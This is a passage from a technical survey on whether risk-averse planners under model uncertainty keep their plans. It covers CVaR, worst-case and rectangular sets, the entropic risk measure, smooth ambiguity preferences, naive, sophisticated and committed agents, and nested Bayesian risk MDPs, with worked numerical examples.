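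Additivity and scaling imply that a return has the same score as the average of n independent copies of it. As n grows, that average converges to the mean, so under the continuity assumption the score must be the mean. Benyamine and colleagues also show that using different risk measures in the objective and the Bellman equation adds no criteria to the list.

These theorems do not determine whether an agent will keep its plan. The two-state example has only one policy, so the agent has no plan to reverse, and an agent that maximises expected return keeps its plan in every MDP. The equation for expected return fails only because the state omits the agent's beliefs, and adding them corrects it. After one step in which the agent stays in Start, the posterior mean of X rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the expected return from there rises to about 1.545. With that value on the right-hand side, the equation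 gives the correct result, 1 + ½ · ½ · 1.545 ≈ 1.386.

Planning backwards cannot always find the best plan under CVaR. In the four-model example, the best plan after bad news depends on whether C and D yield 100 or 10, although the belief state is the same in both versions. An agent that plans backwards chooses its action at that belief state by considering only what can happen afterwards. Whatever formula it uses, it must therefore choose the same action in both versions, which is wrong in one of them.

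### The worst case and rectangular sets

The worst case is the only cautious criterion on the list, but the choice it recommends reverses in the noisy-signal example. Before the signal arrives, following it has a worst case of 90, which is better than the safe 60. After it arrives, both models are still possible and the bet returns 0 under one of them, so the agent takes the safe 60.

The theorem does not apply there because the example lacks product structure. Each model fixes both the signal that the agent will probably see and the bet that pays. Economists have a more general name for the missing property, rectangularity, and Epstein and Schneider showed in 2003 that it makes a worst-case agent dynamically consistent. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2024), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, write out the condition for a signal with two possible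 values. Let M be the set of probability distributions that the agent considers at the start, and M₁ and M₂ the sets it considers after each signal. M is rectangular if

M = { w · p₁ + (1 − w) · p₂ : w_min ≤ w ≤ w_max, p₁ in M₁, p₂ in M₂ }

Here w is the probability of the first signal. An adversary who wants to hurt the agent can pick w, p₁ and p₂ independently, so the worst case of a plan breaks up into

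min over w of { w · (worst case after signal 1) + (1 − w) · (worst case after signal 2) }

Raising the worst case after one signal never lowers this total, so the agent can optimise after each signal separately, much as it can with the expectation. Rectangularity is also necessary for consistency. If M is not rectangular, then for some payoffs a worst-case agent that ignores scenarios the signal has ruled out will break its plan.

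A set that is not rectangular can be enlarged until it is. In the noisy-signal example, the enlarged set includes a model in which the signal is always wrong, with the second model's payoffs after a signal for the first model and the first model's payoffs after a signal for the second. Following the signal earns nothing under this added model, so the agent prefers the safe 60 from the outset and keeps to it. The agent is now consistent, but it gives up a plan worth 90 under both original models to guard against a case that neither of them describes.

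Aryal and Stauber (2014), in *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players*, give an example with an even sharper reversal. Player 1 chooses L, R or O, and player 2 gets a turn only after L or R. Player 2 is nearly certain of R, but allows a chance of, say, 5% that player 1 does something else. If player 1 chooses O, player 2 gets −1. Otherwise player 2 picks M, which pays 101 after R and 0 after L, or N, which pays 100 after R and 101 after L. Before the game, the worst case is always that the 5% goes to O, so player 2 disregards L and plans to play M for certain. Once player 2 gets a turn, O is ruled out and L is the remaining risk. The best worst-case choice is now to play M with probability 1/102 and N otherwise.

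The adversary has a single allowance of 5%, which it uses on O before the game and on L afterwards. The smallest rectangular set containing player 2's beliefs lets the adversary do both at once. With that set, player 2 plans the cautious mixture from the start. Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will observe and in what order. Aryal and Stauber show that this is a problem with more players, because two players with the same beliefs about a third may see different evidence, and a set that is rectangular for one may not be rectangular for the other.

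CVaR's tail moves for the same reason. In the four-model example, CVaR at 0.5 is the worst case over weightings that give no model more than 0.5. If the adversary puts all the weight on A and B, it has to split it equally, and the gamble is worth 25. With less weight on the pair, it could give A a larger share. How the adversary can divide the weight on bad news therefore depends on the total placed there, and rectangularity forbids that dependence. The enlarged set includes a weighting with everything on A, which lowers the gamble's initial score to 0, so the agent plans to play safe from the start.

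*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) treats the distributions as the opinions of a board of experts, such as climate scientists advising on emissions. If the experts disagree about two policies, the board judges each policy by the most pessimistic opinion of it. To prevent reversals, the board admits new members, each of whom combines one expert's forecast of the coming evidence with other experts' updated opinions. Bastianello and colleagues derive this enlargement from axioms and accept that a larger board will agree less often. Listening to a single expert would also restore consistency, but they see no objective way to choose one.

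In a robust MDP, rectangularity usually means that the set of models is a product over states, so the worst transitions at one state place no limit on those at another. This product structure lets the worst case pass the test of Benyamine and colleagues. If the support is also convex, learning doesn't change the worst case. An observed transition excludes the models that give it zero probability, but other models arbitrarily close to them remain possible. The plan stays consistent because nothing the agent can learn affects it, so this consistency is of little use to an agent that collects data in order to act less cautiously later.

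### The entropic risk measure

The entropic risk measure comes closer to a cautious criterion that still responds to evidence. For a return Z it is

ERM(Z) = −(1/β) · log E[exp(−β · Z)]

where β > 0 now stands for the strength of risk aversion. As β approaches 0 the measure approaches the expectation, and as β grows it approaches the worst case.

Its useful feature is a tower property like that of the expectation. By definition, E[exp(−βZ) | s] = exp(−β · ERM(Z | s)) for each signal s. Averaging over the signals gives

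E[exp(−βZ)] = Σ p_s · exp(−β · ERM(Z | s))

and taking logarithms and dividing by −β gives ERM(Z) = ERM(ERM(Z | s)). The initial score is thus the entropic measure of the later scores and rises whenever any of them rises. Rewards already collected make no difference either. If c is the reward so far and W the reward to come, the exponential of the sum factorises, and ERM(c + W) = c + ERM(W). An agent that applies the measure to its undiscounted total return can therefore plan on belief states:

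V(s, b) = max over a of { −(1/β) · log Σ P_b(s′ | s, a) · exp(−β · [R(s, a) + V(s′, b′)]) }

Its plan survives every update.

Discounting changes the risk aversion that the entropic risk measure (ERM) needs at each step. Because ERM_β(γW) = γ · ERM_βγ(W), the original plan evaluates the return from t steps ahead with a risk aversion of β · γ^t. With γ = 0.9, this falls to about a third of β after ten steps. An agent that restarts with the full β at every step is more cautious than its plan and may abandon it. The agent can avoid this by using β · γ^t at step t, which depends only on the date. The same identity shows that multiplying the return by γ does not simply multiply ERM_β by γ, so the measure fails the conditions for a Bellman equation on physical states.

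The consistency also depends on applying the measure to the total return. If it is applied across the models' expected returns instead, the agent's choice reverses in the noisy-signal example. Before the signal, planning to follow it scores 90 for any β. After the signal, at β = 0.1, the bet is worth −10 · log(0.9 · e^−10 + 0.1), or about 23, so the agent takes the safe 60. The same switch happens for any β above about 0.034. The tower property doesn't prevent it, because each model's return is a plain average over signals and only the outer step uses exponentials. When the measure is applied to the total return, following the signal is worth 23 from the beginning, so the agent never plans to do it.

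The figure of 23 also shows a weakness of the measure. If the worst outcome has probability p, the entropic measure can exceed that outcome by at most log(1/p)/β, which is 23.03 here, so the bet would be worth no more than that even if it paid a million when right. When stakes are large relative to 1/β, the agent behaves almost as if it were planning for the worst case.

### Smooth ambiguity preferences

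Economists use the word ambiguity for uncertainty about which probabilities are correct. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, value a plan by

E_μ[ φ( E_P[u] ) ]

The inner expectation is the plan's expected utility under model P, and the outer one averages over models, weighted by the agent's beliefs μ. A concave φ makes the agent averse to ambiguity. With reward as utility and φ(z) = −exp(−βz), the criterion ranks plans exactly as the entropic measure over models does. Klibanoff and colleagues obtain the worst case in the limit of infinite ambiguity aversion.

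This static criterion is rarely consistent. Savochkin and colleagues fix a signal with two values and ask when an agent with a strictly concave, sufficiently smooth φ keeps its plans and also disregards payoffs in excluded scenarios. Apart from technical conditions, they find three cases:

- The agent's preferences treat the probability of the signal as known.
- No ambiguity remains after the signal.
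- φ is exponential, and the agent's beliefs meet a further condition.

The four-model example belongs to the first case. Each of its models fixes the signal, so the criterion reduces to ordinary expected utility with φ as the utility function, and no reversal occurs. The noisy-signal example fits none of the three cases. Even with an exponential φ, it violates the condition on beliefs, which requires the ranking of continuations after a signal to be the same whatever probability the models assigned to that signal. After the first signal, the better bet is on the first model among models that assigned that signal a probability of 0.9, but on the second model among those that assigned it 0.1. Informative evidence usually violates this condition, so the third case is of little use to an agent that hopes to learn which model is true.

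The same problem arises in finance. *Time-consistency of optimal investment under smooth ambiguity* (2021) studies an investor who does not know the average growth rate of a risky asset and whose utility and φ are both power functions. The strategy that is best at the start resembles the classical solution for a known growth rate, but the investor would later want to change it. The best dynamically consistent strategy gradually takes on more risk.

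Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2009), in *Recursive smooth ambiguity preferences*, avoid the problem by changing the criterion. The agent applies φ afresh at each step:

V(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + γ · φ⁻¹( E_b[ φ( Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′, b′) ) ] ) }

The inner sum averages over random outcomes under one model, and E_b averages over models using the current posterior. These preferences are dynamically consistent and allow dynamic programming on belief states. In the noisy-signal example with β = 0.1, the agent values its position at 60 after either signal, so it also values it at 60 beforehand. Like an agent with a rectangular set, it gives up the plan worth 90. The criterion belongs to the family of nested measures.

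Preferences are monotone if a plan that yields more discounted utility in every scenario is never worse. In *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026) prove that when recursive preferences are also monotone, adding a constant to every outcome must raise the plan's value by the same constant. An agent whose aversion to ambiguity fades as the agent grows richer must therefore give up either recursion or monotonicity.

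They also derive an equation, called generalized rectangularity, that links the initial evaluation to the step-by-step one. The initial score of a plan must equal a one-step score of its later scores, as in the tower property, but the two levels can use different formulas. With learning, there is one such equation for every history. If the agent also likes to hedge, it must evaluate a plan by the minimum, over probability distributions, of expected utility plus a penalty for implausible distributions. The worst case, the entropic measure and CVaR can all be written this way. Of the three, CVaR has no step-by-step evaluation that matches its initial one in general.

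### A test for objectives and constraints

Osogami and Morimura show in their Theorem 1 that a problem is time-consistent if its objective is optimality-consistent and its constraint is non-decreasing. An objective is optimality-consistent if, whenever one plan scores at least as high as another in every possible next state and strictly higher in some, it also scores higher now. A constraint is non-decreasing if a plan that satisfies it now will still satisfy it at the next step, whatever happens. They include the agent's beliefs and its whole history in the state, so time consistency here means only that a plan that is optimal now remains optimal later.

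The expectation and the entropic measure of the total return remain consistent under updating, but CVaR does not. The worst case can also be inconsistent, but only when plans tie. If nothing can raise the worst outcome after bad news, a plan that wastes money after good news scores as well as one that does not, and an agent that chooses the wasteful plan will later regret it. The agent can avoid this regret by choosing the right plan among those tied. Each of the MDPs that Benyamine and colleagues study has a policy that is optimal from every state.

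Constraints can make an optimal plan time-inconsistent even when the objective is a plain expectation. In the four-model example, suppose the agent maximises expected reward subject to earning at least 20 with probability 0.75. Both plans satisfy the constraint at first, and the gamble has the higher mean, 62.5 against 60. After bad news, the gamble earns at least 20 with probability only 0.5, so the agent has to switch to the safe action. A requirement to earn at least 20 under every possible model would have excluded the gamble from the beginning. That constraint is non-decreasing, because evidence can only remove possible outcomes. For softer constraints, Osogami and Morimura suggest imposing them from the outset at every state the plan may reach, which would also lead the agent to play safe from the start in this example.

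A constraint must be non-decreasing to work with every objective, and an objective must be optimality-consistent to work with every constraint. A particular constraint and objective can still be consistent together when one of these two conditions fails.

For each criterion, the table gives the state that a Bellman equation needs and whether the agent keeps its original plan when it re-plans at the same risk level.

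| Criterion | State needed for a Bellman equation | Does the plan survive an update? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation, model redrawn at every step | Physical state | Yes, there is nothing to learn |
| Expectation, fixed model | Belief state | Yes |
| Worst case, product structure and convex support | Physical state | Yes, apart from ties |
| Worst case, models that link different states | More than the belief state | Not in general |
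| Entropic measure of the total return, undiscounted | Belief state | Yes |
| Entropic measure of the total return, discounted | Belief state and date | Only if β shrinks by the factor γ at each step |
| Entropic measure over models, or static smooth ambiguity | More than the belief state | Not in general when evidence is noisy |
| Recursive smooth ambiguity | Belief state | Yes |
| Percentile, CVaR or soft-robust blend over models | More than the belief state | No |
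| CVaR of the total return | More than the belief state | No |

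## What a re-planning agent does

An agent whose criterion is inconsistent can ignore its later changes of mind, allow for them, or prevent them. Economists have studied these options since the 1950s, mostly for consumers who discount the future unevenly. Their analysis also applies to an agent that is learning which model is true. If the agent ignores its later changes of mind, it can lose reward under every model.

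### Re-planning, sophisticated and committed agents

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a consumer who uses up a fixed stock over time and reconsiders the plan at later dates. He left out risk. Unless the consumer discounts at a constant rate, each new plan generally differs from the rest of the old one. Strotz called a consumer who does not notice this a spendthrift. One who notices can precommit by removing later options or penalizing them. If precommitment is impossible, the consumer can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

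According to Tyson's *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* (2007), the terms "naive" (for the agent that overlooks the problem) and "sophisticated" (for the one that plans around it) apparently come from a 1968 paper by Pollak. Tyson says Pollak also found a fault in Strotz's analysis of the sophisticated consumer.

*From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) describes how each agent chooses when decisions come at separate dates. The paper is about stopping problems, such as when to leave a casino, but the procedures work for any criterion. Here h is everything the agent has done and observed so far, and J(h, π) is the score that the criterion gives to policy π from h onwards, using the posterior at h.

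- The committed agent maximises J once, at the start, and afterwards takes whatever action that solution prescribes.
- The re-planning agent maximises J(h, π) afresh at every h, takes the first action of the solution and discards the rest.
- The sophisticated agent works backwards. It finds the best last action for every h that could arise, then the best second-to-last action given those last actions, and so on to the start.

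The sophisticated agent's policy π̂ satisfies one condition at every h:

π̂(h) maximises J(h, a followed by π̂) over actions a

He and Zhou (2021), in *Who Are I*, describe such a policy as an equilibrium of a game between the agent's selves at different dates, in which no self gains by deviating alone. Backward induction finds an equilibrium when there is a last decision, but without a last decision the agent may have several equilibria to choose from. Hernández and Possamaï (2021), in *Me, myself and I*, cite a result that non-exponential discounting over an infinite horizon usually gives multiple solutions with different payoffs. They also cite a stopping problem that has no equilibrium. A sophisticated agent with an unlimited horizon may therefore need a further rule for predicting its own later choices.

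The backward step takes some care under CVaR over models. The agent cannot simply pass the later score back to the earlier date, because the two dates use different posteriors and hence different tails. It has to keep the return under each model P separately. For undiscounted rewards, taking action a at h and then following π̂ returns

W_P(h, a) = r + Σ P(h′ | h, a) · W_P(h′)

where r is the reward for the step and W_P(h′) is the return of π̂ from h′. The agent computes this for every model and only then applies CVaR, with the posterior it holds at h.

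### Paying for an option and not using it

In the four-model example, bad news means that the true model is A or B. The agent then chooses between a safe 20 and a gamble that returns 0 under A and 50 under B. Suppose the gamble is available only if the agent pays a fee of 1 before the signal arrives. The risk level is 0.5 throughout.

| Agent | Pays the fee | After bad news | A | B | C | D | CVaR of these returns before the signal |
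|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-planning | Yes | Safe | 19 | 19 | 99 | 99 | 19 |
| Sophisticated | No | Safe | 20 | 20 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Committed | Yes | Gamble | −1 | 49 | 99 | 99 | 24 |

The re-planning agent compares paying and then gambling, which scores 24, with not paying, which scores 20, so it pays. After bad news, the gamble has a CVaR of −1 and the safe action has a CVaR of 19, so the agent takes the safe action and doesn't use the option it bought. It ends up 1 worse under every model than if it had never paid. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the safe action, so it compares 19 with 20 and doesn't pay. The committed agent pays and gambles.

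The re-planning agent always makes the same first move as the committed agent, because both solve the same problem at the start. At the last decision, it chooses as the sophisticated agent would in the same situation, because neither has later choices to anticipate. These are the only two decisions here, so the re-planning agent chooses its first move as part of a plan that it then abandons at the second.

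Abandoning the gamble is defensible on its own, but no weighting of the models favours paying for it first.

The agent would pay any fee up to 5, the difference between 25 and 20, and lose that amount whichever model is true. The sophisticated agent would pay nothing to keep the gamble available, but it would pay up to 5 for a device that forced it to gamble after bad news. Strotz thought people were buying such a device when they chose savings plans with poor returns. He took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, though he "could use the interest". He thought that people do not precommit more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep options open. This reason for not precommitting is weaker when the plan already specifies what to do after each possible observation, but it still applies to evidence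 that the planner did not foresee.

A re-planning agent can also learn from its own conduct. Hu and Zhou let a naive agent face the same problem repeatedly. In each round, it assumes that it will later act as it did in the previous round, and it re-optimises only the present decision. Each round corrects at least one more decision, working back from the last, so with T periods the agent becomes sophisticated after at most T − 1 rounds. In the fee example one round is enough, because the agent sees that it played safe after bad news and does not pay the next time. An agent that meets the problem only once would have to simulate the rounds.

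An agent can also pay more than once. In Pflug and Pichler's example, where the agent prefers plan Y today but plan X after either signal, suppose it starts with X. Today it will pay up to 2 to exchange X for Y, because X scores 51 and Y scores 53. Tomorrow it will pay up to 1 to change back, whichever signal arrives. It then holds X again and is up to 3 poorer. The losses cannot continue indefinitely, because the agent changes its mind only when new evidence arrives.

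### When re-planning does no harm

Re-planning sometimes helps. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give an example in which the agent must keep the variance of its total loss below a limit. In the first stage it loses 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the second stage it can keep its loss to 10, for a total of 10 or 20, which has a variance of 25. If the limit is below 25, the best permitted plan is to lose 20 in the second stage whenever the first loss is 0, so that the total is always 20 and the variance is zero.

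A committed agent carries this out and wastes 10 in the lucky case. In the same case, a re-planning agent takes the continuation with the smaller loss, because that loss is certain and the continuation now has no variance. It loses 10 or 20 in total, never more than the committed agent, but it breaks the variance limit it set at the start.

The sophisticated agent does not always score better than the re-planning agent on the initial criterion either. With only two decisions, it scores at least as well, ties aside, because both agents would make the same last choice in any given situation and the sophisticated agent picks the best first action given that choice. This argument fails with more decisions, because the sophisticated agent also adjusts its intermediate choices to the later ones it foresees, and these adjustments may benefit the intermediate self at the expense of the first.

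He and Zhou warn that no uniform criterion ranks the three types. They cite O'Donoghue and Rabin's stopping problem, in which a present-biased agent earns an immediate reward by acting. The sophisticated agent is more inclined than the naive one to act too early, so it ends with lower long-run utility.

### The traveller who takes the detour

In the traffic example of Osogami and Morimura, the agent suffers a sure loss even though nobody charges it a fee. The agent is a traveller driving from A to C by way of B or B′, each 10 minutes from A. A link road from B′ to B takes 5 minutes. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveller finds out which when they reach B or B′. The hidden traffic condition represents the unknown model.

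From B, the drive to C takes 50 minutes in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. From B′, it takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 with probability 0.2, so the drive time is uncertain even when the traveller knows that traffic is busy.

The traveller minimises expected travel time, subject to a limit of 130 minutes on the entropic risk measure 10 · log E[exp(X/10)], where X is the travel time in minutes.

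| Strategy | Expected minutes | Entropic measure |
|---|---|---|
| A to B to C | 72.0 | 104.0 |
| A to B′ to C | 75.2 | 127.8 |
| A to B′ to B to C | 77.0 | 109.0 |
| A to B′, then through B if normal, direct if busy | 71.2 | 127.8 |
| A to B′, then direct if normal, through B if busy | 81.0 | 109.1 |

The best plan takes 71.2 minutes on average, so the traveller sets out for B′. If traffic is normal, the detour through B is quicker, and the traveller takes it as planned. If traffic is busy, the entropic measure of the direct road rises to 143.9, which is over the limit, because the 150-minute drive now has a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.04. The detour is certain to take 125 minutes in all, so the traveller takes it instead. The traveller therefore drives from A to B′ to B to C in either condition, and arrives 5 minutes later than by going straight to B.

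The inconsistency comes from the risk constraint, since expected time alone would never cause a reversal. A sophisticated traveller would predict the detour and drive straight to B, averaging 72.0 minutes. A committed traveller would average 71.2 minutes, which is only 0.8 minutes less, whereas re-planning adds 5 minutes every time.

Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, get the same detour from two other criteria. One caps the variance of travel time at 360 instead of using the entropic limit. The best plan has a variance of 358.5, but in busy traffic the direct road's variance exceeds 1,000.

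The other criterion is CVaR with no constraint, under which the traveller minimises the mean of the longest fifth of travel times. Two plans tie for the minimum at 96 minutes, and both begin with B′. In busy traffic, the longest fifth of drives on the direct road averages 150 minutes, while the detour always takes 115. In normal traffic, the direct road takes 60 minutes and the detour takes 55. The traveller therefore again takes the detour whatever the traffic.

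Osogami and Morimura apply CVaR to the total travel time. If CVaR were applied over models instead, the traveller would keep the plan, because once the traffic is known, no model uncertainty remains and the criterion reduces to the expected time from B′. In busy traffic, that time is 86 minutes by the direct road and 115 by the detour.

### Planned and implemented portfolios

Rudloff, Street and Valladão (2014), in *Time Consistency and Risk Averse Dynamic Decision Models*, measured how much an investor loses by re-planning, varying the horizon and the weight λ on CVaR at α = 0.05. The investor comes from the 2011 paper by Rudloff and colleagues and has a risky asset that doubles or halves each period.

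For each λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each horizon from 2 to 10 periods, they calculated two values. The planned value is the best score on the initial objective. The implemented value is the score, on the same objective, of the decisions that an investor makes by solving the problem again every period. Their measure is

gap = (planned value − implemented value) / planned value

With two periods and λ = 0.5, as in the 2011 example, the gap is 9.09%. A sophisticated investor would foresee the later switch to the safe asset and hold it from the start, scoring 1 compared with 1.03 for the original plan. About 3 percentage points of the gap come from being unable to commit, and about 6 from failing to foresee the change of mind.

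The table gives a selection of the gaps.

| Weight on CVaR, λ | 2 periods | 4 periods | 6 periods | 8 periods | 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.60% | 1.80% | 0.40% | 0.13% | 0.08% |
| 0.5 | 9.09% | 27.95% | 28.99% | 28.35% | 28.12% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 20.90% | 49.37% | 51.95% | 51.80% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 2.54% | 29.67% | 63.03% | 67.58% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 0.41% | 14.17% | 63.09% |

At λ = 0 the investor only maximises the mean, and at λ = 1 it always chooses the safe asset, so both gaps are zero. In between, the gaps are small up to λ = 0.3 and jump at 0.4, where the two-period gap is 13.64%. The jump comes from the final period, when moving one unit of wealth into the risky asset adds 0.25 to the mean and takes 0.5 from the worst outcome. The score changes by 0.25(1 − λ) − 0.5λ, which is positive only if λ is below one-third. Above one-third, the investor always chooses the safe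 asset in the final period, even where earlier plans relied on taking more risk after gains.

When λ is below one-third, the investor can instead deviate by taking more risk than planned. With λ = 0.3 and two periods, the best initial plan is to put everything in the risky asset and move to safety after a loss. But after a loss, the investor solves the problem again and stays in the risky asset.

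Longer horizons make the problem worse for cautious investors because they leave more time for the growth the investor plans on. At λ = 0.9, the gap is zero for horizons of up to five periods, since the plan is to stay safe. With ten periods, the prospect of repeated doubling makes early risk look worthwhile, so the investor takes some but later declines the bets that were supposed to justify it.

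The 63% gap is a share of a planned value that includes growth the investor would never have pursued, so it is not a 63% loss of wealth. The investor also knows the odds throughout, so these figures measure the gap that re-planning creates when only the outcomes are uncertain. The 2014 calculations do not cover an investor who is still learning the odds and whose posterior therefore changes too.

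### Predicting a re-planning agent

A re-planning agent breaks its plans in a predictable way. Its next action depends on the physical state, the posterior, the risk level and, with a fixed horizon, the number of steps left. An observer who knows these, and how the agent breaks ties, can predict that action by solving the agent's current problem, without knowing the rest of its history. Osogami and Morimura imagine a second traveller who starts at B′ and already knows the traffic. Under CVaR, a re-planning traveller who arrives at B′ from A acts the same way as this second traveller.

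A committed agent is harder to predict from its present situation. In the four-model example, whether it gambles after bad news depends on what it would have earned under C and D, so an observer must also know the original problem.

To forecast a later action, the observer updates the posterior along each possible sequence of observations and solves the problem the agent will face at the end of it. In the four-model example, an agent that knew only that A or B was true would play safe at any α below 5/6. The observer therefore needs only a rough idea of α, unless α is close to 5/6. Computation can be a greater obstacle, because optimising the percentile or the soft-robust blend is NP-hard in general.

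The re-planning agent's announced plan, by contrast, is reliable only for the first action. If the agent says before the signal that it will gamble after bad news, it correctly reports the solution to its current problem but wrongly predicts what it will do. In Pflug and Pichler's example, the prediction is wrong after both signals. A sophisticated agent does what it announces, so an observer can rely on its plan.

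The observer must also know when the agent re-plans. Strotz's consumer follows each plan until he reconsiders it, so his actual path is made up of pieces of successive plans. In the fee example, an agent that does not reconsider between the signal and the gamble behaves like a committed one. Chow and Pavone describe a plan that violates a CVaR limit at the start but satisfies it in both of the states that can follow. An agent therefore rejects this plan if it assesses the plan at the start, but accepts it if it waits a step.

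Inferring the agent's goals from its behaviour is harder. Tyson quotes an earlier remark by Blackorby and colleagues that naive behaviour, seen afterwards, "makes no sense from any point of view". In the fee example, an observer who sees the agent pay and then play safe cannot explain both actions by any single criterion that prefers higher returns, because not paying would have been better under every model. The agent did both because it applied its criterion twice, with a different posterior each time.

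### How the drift fades with evidence

As evidence accumulates, reversals caused by uncertainty about the model die out. Suppose that the posterior gives the true model a probability of 1 − η. For a given plan, let z be its return under the true model, and R the range of its returns across all the models. Then

|CVaR − z| ≤ (η/α) · R

In the reweighting form of CVaR, the false models together can receive at most η/α of the weight. Shifting that much weight away from the true model lowers the average return by at most (η/α) · R. This bound is uninformative when η is larger than α, because it then exceeds R. CVaR also never exceeds the posterior mean, which is at most z + η · R.

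The percentile does better when η is small. If η is below both ε and 1 − ε, the percentile equals z exactly. The plan returns at least z with probability at least 1 − η, so z meets the constraint. It returns more than z with probability at most η, so no higher value meets it.

These bounds also show when the agent will choose the plan that is best under the true model. Suppose that plan beats every alternative by at least g under the true model, and R is the largest range of any plan. Each plan's CVaR differs from its value under the true model by at most (η/α) · R, so CVaR ranks the best plan first whenever η is below αg/(2R).

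In the noisy-signal example, a bet on the favoured model scores 100(1 − η/α) and the safe alternative scores 60, so the agent bets once η is below 0.4α. With signals of accuracy 0.9, each agreeing signal multiplies the odds on the favoured model by 9, so the number needed before the agent bets grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Two agreeing signals are enough for α = 0.2, three for α = 0.01 and four for α = 0.001.

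The derivation assumes that the criterion averages out chance within each model. CVaR of the total return doesn't do this, so with more data it approaches the CVaR of the total return under the true model, which still reflects chance. The traveller and the investor reverse their plans even though they know the odds, so more data would not stop them.

The posterior must also concentrate on the true model, which it cannot do if the agent's cautious actions reveal nothing about which model is true. Such an agent stops revising its plan because its beliefs no longer change, but it also stays cautious. If none of the candidate models is true, the posterior may settle on a false one, and the agent will lose its caution without good reason.

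Reversals are most likely at the start, when the posterior is still spread over many models. Some early choices are final, so they stand even after the drift fades. In the noisy-signal example, an agent with α = 0.2 that must decide after one signal takes the safe 60. If it can wait for a second signal without penalty, it waits, because a plan to follow the second signal scores 90. It then bets if the two signals agree and takes the 60 if they disagree. The signals are both right with probability 0.81 and disagree with probability 0.18, so its expected return under either model is 81 + 10.8 = 91.8, about 50% more than the 60 it gets when it must decide after one signal.

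The same holds over long horizons. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step and γ is 0.99, so the discounted total is at most 100. If the reversals stop after five steps and the agent can undo their effects without losing more reward, it loses at most about 4.9. If during those five steps it sells equipment that it will need later and cannot replace, it can also lose most of the remaining 95.

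## Nested criteria that apply risk aversion at every step

An agent with a nested criterion values each future position, from the start, at the score it will give that position when it gets there. Its evaluations at different dates therefore cannot conflict, and it avoids the sure losses of re-planning. However, its score lacks the plain meaning of a static CVaR, and its choices depend on when evidence arrives.

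### The Bayesian risk MDP

Lin and colleagues describe each step by a known rule that combines the state s, the action a and a random quantity ξ, such as customer demand. The distribution of ξ is unknown, and each model P is one candidate for it. With rewards in place of their costs, and CVaR as the risk measure, the agent maximises

CVaR over P₀ ~ b₀ of E_P₀[ r₀ + CVaR over P₁ ~ b₁ of E_P₁[ r₁ + … ] ]

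Each b is the posterior on the date in question. At every step the agent first averages over chance within each model and then applies CVaR across the models. After it sees ξ, it updates b to b′ by Bayes' rule. The objective then has a Bellman equation on belief states:

V(s, b) = max over a of CVaR over P ~ b of { Σ P(ξ) · [r(s, a, ξ) + V(s′, b′)] }

where the inner sum runs over the values of ξ, and s′ is the state that ξ leads to.

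The plan is time consistent because CVaR is monotone. If the agent raises its score at one later belief state without lowering it at any other, the quantity in braces does not fall under any model, so the current score does not fall either. The best continuation from each belief state is therefore part of a best plan today. If the agent solves its problem again later, it solves the same equation and gets the same answer.

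The nested agent avoids the re-planning agent's mistakes. Like the sophisticated agent, it refuses to pay 1 for a gamble that it would later decline. In Pflug and Pichler's example, static CVaR ranks plan Y higher today but plan X higher after either signal. Nested CVaR at 2/3 scores X at 54.25 and Y at 53.25, so the nested agent prefers X from the start and never pays to switch.

At its last decision, an agent with a nested criterion still chooses as a re-planning agent would. In the noisy-signal example at α = 0.2, it takes the safe 60 and gives up the plan worth 90. An agent with recursive smooth ambiguity preferences does the same. Nesting removes the disagreement between the agent's earlier and later judgements by adopting the later one, even when no weighting of the models supports it.

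Rojas and Lee (2025) argue in *Ergodic Risk Measures* that a nested criterion cannot suit an agent that keeps learning indefinitely, because time consistency prevents future observations from changing how risky one prospect is relative to another. Their definition of time consistency doesn't imply this. It requires only that if one prospect will be judged no riskier than another at the next date, whatever happens, it is also judged no riskier now. Which prospect is judged riskier can still depend on what the agent observes. A Bayesian risk agent changes its behaviour in response to evidence, following a plan it has already made.

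### Solving the equation

The belief state is continuous even when there are few models, so an exact solution is rarely practical. Lin and colleagues start from the threshold form of CVaR. Fixing a threshold for each step lets them represent each candidate plan by a function that gives its contribution to the score under each model. The number of these functions grows very fast going backward from the last step. With five actions and two possible outcomes, there are 5 at the last step, 5 · 5² = 125 one step earlier and 5 · 125² = 78,125 one step before that.

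The approximation keeps only one function per action by picking a single continuation for each model instead of a separate one for each outcome. An outer loop then adjusts the thresholds by gradient descent, which works well if the costs and the transition rule are convex.

The exact method, which uses a grid of posteriors, took about 66 seconds on a betting problem and 49 minutes on an inventory problem. The approximation took 5 seconds and just under 4 minutes.

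Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Approximate Bilevel Difference Convex Programming for Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes*, point out that the earlier approximation scales poorly to long horizons and has no guarantee on its error. They extend the criterion to an infinite horizon with discount factor γ. Applying the Bellman operator to any two value functions leaves them at most γ times as far apart, so the Bellman equation has exactly one solution, and a policy that depends only on the belief state attains it. Their algorithm solves the problem on a finite set of posteriors, computes upper and lower bounds on the true value, and adds reachable posteriors to narrow the gap between them. It requires a finite set of models.

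### Betting and inventory tests

In the betting problem, a gambler plays six rounds and stakes 0, 1, 2, 3 or 5 units in each. A win pays 2 per unit and a loss costs 1, so betting is profitable on average if the win rate exceeds one-third. The gambler considers six possible win rates between 0.1 and 0.9 and starts with ten past results. In the inventory problem, a manager restocks a warehouse over six periods without knowing average demand, and pays 4 for each unit left over and 6 for each unit short.

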